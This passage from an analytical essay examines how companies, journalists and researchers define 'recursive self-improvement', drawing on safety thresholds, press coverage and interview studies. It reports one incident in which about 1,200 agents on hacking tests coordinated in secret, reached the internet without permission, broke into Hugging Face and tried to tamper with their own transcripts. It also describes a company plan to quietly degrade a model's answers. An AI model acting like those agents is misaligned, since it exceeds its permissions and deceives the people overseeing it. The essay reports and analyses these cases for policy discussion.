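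Such a wait also sets a minimum length for each round, which in Ord's analysis rules out a singularity. But the rule would need to define "much stronger", because otherwise a company could build ten slightly stronger models in a row and never have to wait.

Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December 2026 that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That estimate covers a single delay at one company, so it doesn't show what would happen if every leading company had to wait 60 to 90 days in every round.

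Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary limits, but a weaker reason to reject a law that outsiders enforce.

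Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and says companies should not escape liability just by complying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

### One company under every rule

Suppose agents write nearly all the code for a company's next model, while people choose the research directions and approve the release. A generation of progress that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes 12, so the company progresses about 1.7 times as fast. For simplicity, suppose that 2024 is the right baseline for every rule and that AI caused the speedup.

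| Rule | Does the company cross the line? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably | The agents probably help each researcher at least as much as a mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not on speed | A generation would have to take 4 weeks |
| Google, acceleration | Arguably | 1.7 times may or may not be "substantially" faster |
| Google, automation | Unclear | It depends on whether the agents could also choose the directions |
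| Anthropic, replacing all research staff | Unclear | The same |
| Anthropic, doubling | Not yet | A generation would have to take 10 weeks, or the company would have to expect this |
| Beijing red line | Unclear | It depends on whether approving the project or the release is enough |
| RAISE Act | No such line | The duty to publish a framework depends on the developer's size, whoever writes the code |
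| Amodei's proposed wait | If the new model is much stronger | The model would have to wait before helping with the next one |

The answers for Google and Anthropic are "unclear" because their thresholds depend on what agents could do, which may be more than they currently do. People may choose the research directions because the agents are bad at choosing them, or because the company wants people in charge. In the second case, the agents might already be able to replace the whole research staff, which would cross Anthropic's threshold if the cost were low enough. OpenAI's other test for Critical, a superhuman research scientist, also concerns ability. To apply these thresholds, the company would have to let the agents choose directions in a trial and compare the results, since its everyday records show only how it has chosen to divide the work.

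If a generation took 9 weeks, the company would cross Anthropic's speed threshold but be far from OpenAI's. If a generation took 4 weeks and the company kept up that pace for several months, it would count as recursively self-improving under OpenAI's definition, even though people still chose every research direction.

Human approval of the release may also come too late to affect the loop. A company can use a new model for its own research long before selling it, so the model may already have spent months working on its successor by the time people approve its release. Google's framework requires a full assessment of critical capabilities before a model's first external release, though Google may run some checks earlier. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated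 research than the models it has already analysed.

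## Whether loose use misleads risk assessment and public debate

Safety policies define what counts as self-improvement, but journalists, investors and campaigners often use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) without defining it. Critics of the phrase think this misleads people about risk.

Loose use of the term does harm only when someone reasons from it. One mistake is to treat evidence for one kind of RSI as evidence for another, for example by citing a coding assistant that edits its own instructions as a sign that AI will soon build its own successor. Another is to draw a conclusion that needs all six classic assumptions, such as a sudden and permanent loss of control, from a system that meets only two. Either mistake can cause a false alarm, in which the argument for danger fails, even if there is danger for other reasons. The opposite error is false reassurance, where someone concludes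 that there is no risk because today's systems are not "real" RSI. People can also seem to disagree when they are making true statements about different things.

A simple check is to replace the phrase with the name of the specific kind and see whether the claim still holds.

### What Anthropic wrote and how the press reported it

In the essay Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, Favaro and Clark defined RSI as an AI developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said it had not yet happened and was not inevitable. They described three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, which they thought unlikely. In another, which they expected, AI does much of the development but people still set the direction and judge the results. The last is full RSI, which they found plausible if current trends continue.

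Fortune covered the essay in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), and Axios covered it in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*.

| | Anthropic's essay | Nolan in Fortune | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | "Sooner than most institutions are prepared for", possibly | AI "may soon be capable of improving itself" | "Soon it will be able to advance itself" |
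| How likely | Not inevitable; people will probably keep setting the direction | Not yet reached | "The likely next step" |
| A pause | Wants the option, and expects to join a pause if others verifiably do | "Urges a global pause" in the headline, with conditions in the text | Not mentioned |

Fortune's headline presented an option as a demand, although the article included the conditions. Axios applied the word "likely" to full RSI, while Favaro and Clark had applied it to the future in which people stay in charge of research. Axios also quoted the essay as saying that AI could build successors "in the near future". By August the text on Anthropic's site read only "in the future", so Anthropic may have edited it in the meantime.

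All three accounts define RSI in nearly the same way, so the phrase's ambiguity explains none of these differences. The reporters overstated how soon and how likely the event was, which they could have done with any term.

An earlier story is better evidence that the phrase itself can mislead. On 7 May, Axios reported on a new research agenda in which the Anthropic Institute saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, and told readers that this process is known as RSI. The institute seems to have meant something else by the term. TechRadar quotes a passage about how measurements of AI research might provide "early warning signals for recursive self-improvement", which suggests that RSI had not yet begun. It had begun by the definition Axios gave in May, but not by the one Axios gave four weeks later. A regular reader could have concluded that Anthropic had withdrawn a claim, when only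 the definition had changed.

### Alarm from mismatched evidence

In June, the regional news outlet NE Herald explained Anthropic's essay using a definition of recursive self-improvement from the AI Alignment Forum, in which a system adjusts its own functionality. It then reported Anthropic's figures on engineers' output, which are about people writing code with AI and don't show a model adjusting itself.

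Specialists sometimes use the term loosely too. The Institute for Security and Technology, describing its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, defines RSI as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code, then using the improved version to improve further, in a compounding loop. The institute writes that this property is "now emerging" in AI companies, where systems automate portions of their own development. Partial automation is well documented, but the evidence that the gains compound is much weaker.

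*What "RSI" means and why some fear it* (Scribner, 2026), published by Axios on 22 September, links a longer chain of dangers. It introduces the fear as "AI learning to make itself unstoppable" and cites a figure that AI now leads about 26 per cent of Anthropic's research. It then adds AI that resists being modified, self-copying systems that compete for money and computing power, and unwanted traits that pass between models. These dangers depend on different assumptions, and the 26 per cent figure supports none of them.

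One of Scribner's examples is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This was a serious failure of control, but the agents were neither improving themselves nor building a successor. It would be just as worrying even if AI progress had stopped the day before. Chan and colleagues use the incident more carefully, to illustrate how agents can act outside the limits people set, which matters more when agents do AI research.

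Loose use of the term can also lead people to assume that faster models mean a transformed economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the two, because wider effects also depend on how quickly people adopt the models and on other bottlenecks. Favaro and Clark agree, pointing out in their essay that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward.

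### When both sides are right

On 19 September 2026, the Associated Press published a story that Fortune ran as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). It noted that AI companies define RSI differently, and quoted two experts who also used the term differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said a kind of RSI had been going on for a while, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the move towards full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

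These statements don't conflict, since someone could accept that models have helped build models for years and still think it reckless to remove people from the process. But the shared phrase obscures a disagreement about facts. Thickstun said that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps, while Aguirre thought the companies were now much closer to such leaps.

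Readers of the same AP story also got different first impressions. Fortune put Aguirre's remark in the headline, while ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) told readers that leading labs thought the scenario was near. AP wrote that the prospect of models teaching themselves "appears ever closer to reality". The same day, The News International's *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?* (2026) used similar wording but reported that RSI "is now turning into a reality" because models had started teaching themselves.

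Loose use of the term can affect decisions as well as public debate. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it planned to make the model less effective at some machine-learning questions without telling the user, and cited RSI as a reason. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison thought the justification felt "pretty science-fiction", and Anthropic backed down after widespread criticism. Yet by Willison's own broad definition, RSI is already happening. It would have been more useful to debate whether answers to those particular questions could help someone build a dangerous system, which can't be settled by calling the work RSI.

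### "Not here yet" as reassurance

In June 2026, the education company DeepLearning.AI published *RSI Is the New AGI*, which compares excitement about RSI to excitement about artificial general intelligence. It describes RSI as a loop that continues "ad infinitum" once it begins, and calls it a distant prospect. It also rejects a temporary global pause as a bad idea that "empowers doomsayers".

Much of that distance comes from defining recursive self-improvement as an endless loop. Hardly anyone expects a real loop to continue forever, so no system could meet that definition, however fast or dangerous it became. The remoteness of an endless loop is not a good argument against a pause, though there are respectable ones, including Favaro and Clark's worry that a pause could let the least cautious developers catch up.

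In *Recursive Self-Improvement: Big Lie or Just Wrong?*, software consultant Heusser (2026) argues more bluntly that AI companies "seem to have subtly changed the definition", and answers "No" to the question of whether RSI can work. The complaint about the definition has some merit. But if companies now mean something different by the term, an argument that the original kind is impossible doesn't show that the new kind is harmless.

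The legal scholar Peter Salib avoided this mistake two years earlier. His paper *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) disputes the classic assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. Salib thinks his argument should lower estimates of existential risk from AI, but he explicitly does not use it against careful regulation. He writes that self-improvement is one of many paths to catastrophe, and that AI without it could still hack, deceive people or help terrorists make biological weapons.

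His argument also applies only to an AI that decides whether to improve itself. In automated AI research, a company makes that decision, and its agents may do the work even if they would not have chosen to.

Some dangers of automated research arise before AI meets any strict threshold for recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. This loss can begin when an engineer stops reading most of the code, long before AI can build a successor alone.

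### Selling the goal

Investors have a reason to prefer a broad meaning, since it lets a start-up present modest results as steps towards an enormous goal. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* explains why the venture capital firm co-led a $650 million investment in a start-up of that name, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. It argues that because AI is code and AI can now write code, the self-improvement loop can close.

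"AI is code" is true of a scaffold or a training program, but not of the weights, which hold most of a model's ability. GV also combines self-modification (a system that rewrites its own codebase) with automated research (a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs" that is meant to work first on the science of AI). Four people at the company helped write the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edited only its scaffold. That experience is relevant, but it doesn't show that the larger plan will work.

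The pitch only briefly mentions its most consequential part, which is that the system is supposed to write its own benchmarks and so would help decide what counts as an improvement. That would move it from bounded self-refinement towards the open-ended kind, of which Chen and colleagues found almost no examples in their survey.

GV's pitch isn't false, because it describes an aim rather than a result. A financial motive doesn't make a claim untrue, either. Nolan reports that some observers suspected hype when Anthropic published its essay, about a week after it filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Outsiders can best judge such claims by asking what a company has measured.

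### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026) makes the most careful case that people infer too much from the evidence. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks with answers that a program can check, as in the loop with 1,000 math problems. Coding is one such task, which helps explain why models have become much better at it. Salvaggio argues that better scores on these tasks don't show that models have the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially.

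One experiment cited in the article tested some of those abilities. Researchers gave agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a large AI conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and judge the outcome, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents could build the software for the experiments but failed badly at the rest, and they kept going when an approach was obviously not working.

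This is a good objection to treating benchmark gains as proof that AI can soon do research alone. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI speeds up research under human direction, because a person can decide when the agents should abandon a failing approach. AI may also develop this judgement. Chan and colleagues cite results in which AI was, in some situations, better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

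Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise. Something similar happened to R-Zero, which trained on its own increasingly faulty questions. But the comparison assumes a fully enclosed system, while AI companies use outside tests and people to redirect their agents.

The article's question about what exactly the "self" is leads to a practical one. Each loop relies on a signal in place of human judgement, so readers need to know what that signal is and how well it works for the task.

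### Do researchers disagree about words or facts?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

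Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the dispute is about "recursive", not "self-improvement". Interviewees accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but 16 of them at some point doubted that these improvements would lead to further improvements.

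Some of the disagreement is clearly about facts. Participants heard the same definitions and, according to Field and colleagues, used the main terms in fairly similar ways. They still disagreed about whether AI needs a breakthrough before it can come up with important new ideas or recognise them, and clearer definitions will not settle that question.

Field reports three explanations from the interviewees: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, those inside have watched progress beat expectations, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too. One participant said that people who raise the subject in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

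But the definitions left room for misunderstanding. The interviewers described systems for automating AI research as those "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A good coding assistant might already have qualified in 2025. They had broadened an earlier definition, which required systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A participant who called such systems a severe risk could have had either kind of system in mind.

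The definition of an intelligence explosion had the opposite problem. It required both ever faster progress and, past a certain point, no need for people, so a participant who expected rapid acceleration with people still in charge had no obvious answer. The list of definitions for participants did not include RSI.

The split is therefore probably more about facts and experience than about words, but the interviews can't show how much each contributes, since nobody answered the same question under two definitions. The sample wasn't random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The first author developed the categories alone. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

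In the summary, Field writes that the researchers do not disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, but according to the paper, two participants clearly dismissed the idea.

### The case for one broad name

The defenders of broad use have a point that the boundaries between meanings can be unclear. Suppose a company keeps improving one model through further training, which Chan and colleagues mention as a way to avoid training runs that take months. If agents choose the method and the model writes the training data, the process is both automated research and training on self-generated data. After twenty rounds, nobody could say for certain whether the result was a successor or a changed version of the old model.

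Using one name loosely can also keep attention on the trend. Ken Huang argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement: A Technical Deep Dive* (2026) that even a weak and heavily supervised loop changes the question from whether AI can help researchers to which parts of their work still need people. Clark told Axios that Anthropic wanted to "socialize the concept" and inform lawmakers before they heard about it in earnest.

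A third argument is that strict definitions let people keep raising the standard. Whenever a system passes a test, a sceptic can reply that it didn't test for real RSI. Field's interviewees named milestones such as an AI training and deploying a new model by itself. Field writes that AI has since passed some of the milestones they named, but few people concluded that RSI had arrived.

The argument about boundaries shows only that some cases need two labels. The argument about attention can backfire, because if RSI has been under way for years, as Thickstun says, a warning that it is coming sounds late or silly. The worry about rising standards is fair when people speak of "true" RSI without saying what would qualify. It is less fair as a criticism of Favaro and Clark, whose definition is close to what Good described in 1965. A written, dated criterion would stop sceptics from raising the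 standard and companies from lowering it.

### An experiment on the phrase itself

Quotations show what people wrote, not what readers concluded. To find out whether the phrase changes judgements of risk, researchers would need to keep the facts the same and vary only the wording. They could randomly assign people to read one of two short descriptions, with or without the label "recursive self-improvement", and ask for the chance that the system contributes to a catastrophe within ten years. Suppose the average answers were these:

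| Description | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot revises its own drafts | 5% | 20% |
| Agents do most of the research for the next model | 25% | 30% |

In this invented example, the label makes people more worried about both systems, but it also shrinks the difference between them from 20 points to 10. The smaller difference is the sign of confusion. If the label had added 10 points to each answer, people would have been more worried but no worse at telling the systems apart.

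If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 200 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect such a narrowing four times out of five. The researchers should also ask factual questions, such as whether the system changes its own weights, and survey journalists and legislative staff as well as the general public.

A second version could test the split between companies and universities. Half the researchers would estimate the chance of "RSI by 2030", and the other half the chance of a specific event, such as an AI producing a better successor with no human decision along the way. If company and university researchers differed on the first question but agreed on the second, their disagreement would mostly be about what the term means.

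### Drop the term, qualify it or report the facts

METR's economists dropped RSI as a technical term. That keeps their own work clear, but readers still have to learn the term because OpenAI's safety framework uses it to define its Critical level. Substitute terms can also acquire several meanings, as "explosive growth" has.

A better way to avoid the phrase is to argue from quantities, which readers can challenge without first agreeing on what counts as RSI. Chan and colleagues, for example, use *r*, the return to research effort. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, progress would speed up if *r* were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and discuss why limited data or computing power could make these misleading.

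Qualifiers are shorter, but there are already too many sets of them, including hard and easy, prosaic and maximalist, and lossy. Jackson's contrast between routine AI development and "true" RSI needs a list of what routine development lacks. Shortening the phrase to "self-improving AI", as Perrigo (2026) did in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, doesn't help, because that could also describe a chatbot correcting a cover letter.

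The most informative remedy is to report four facts whenever someone claims self-improvement: the kind, the evaluator, the human role and the measured speed.

| System | Kind | Evaluator | Human role | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-modification of the scaffold | Programming tests | Chose the tests and designed the loop | From 20 to 50 per cent of tasks in about two weeks |
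| Karpathy's autoresearch | Automated AI research | Prediction score after five minutes of training | Set the goal and chose the starting model | 11 per cent less training time after two days |
| Anthropic's model development | Automated AI research | Benchmarks and staff judgement | Sets priorities and decides which results to trust | About twice the earlier pace, perhaps 1.3 or 3 times |

The second row is easy to tell from the third, although both systems do automated research. A writer can state the four facts in a paragraph, though not in a headline.

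Companies hold most of the necessary data. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. They suggest that companies send governments and outside auditors standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, who oversees the agents and what incidents occur. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Economists need this information to estimate *r*.

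Precise reporting also has drawbacks. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues warned that the more concrete a red line is, the further it gets from the abstract risk behind it. A company could report all four facts accurately and still miss a hidden trait in its next model. A measured speed also means little without an agreed baseline, as the dispute over Anthropic's factor of two showed.
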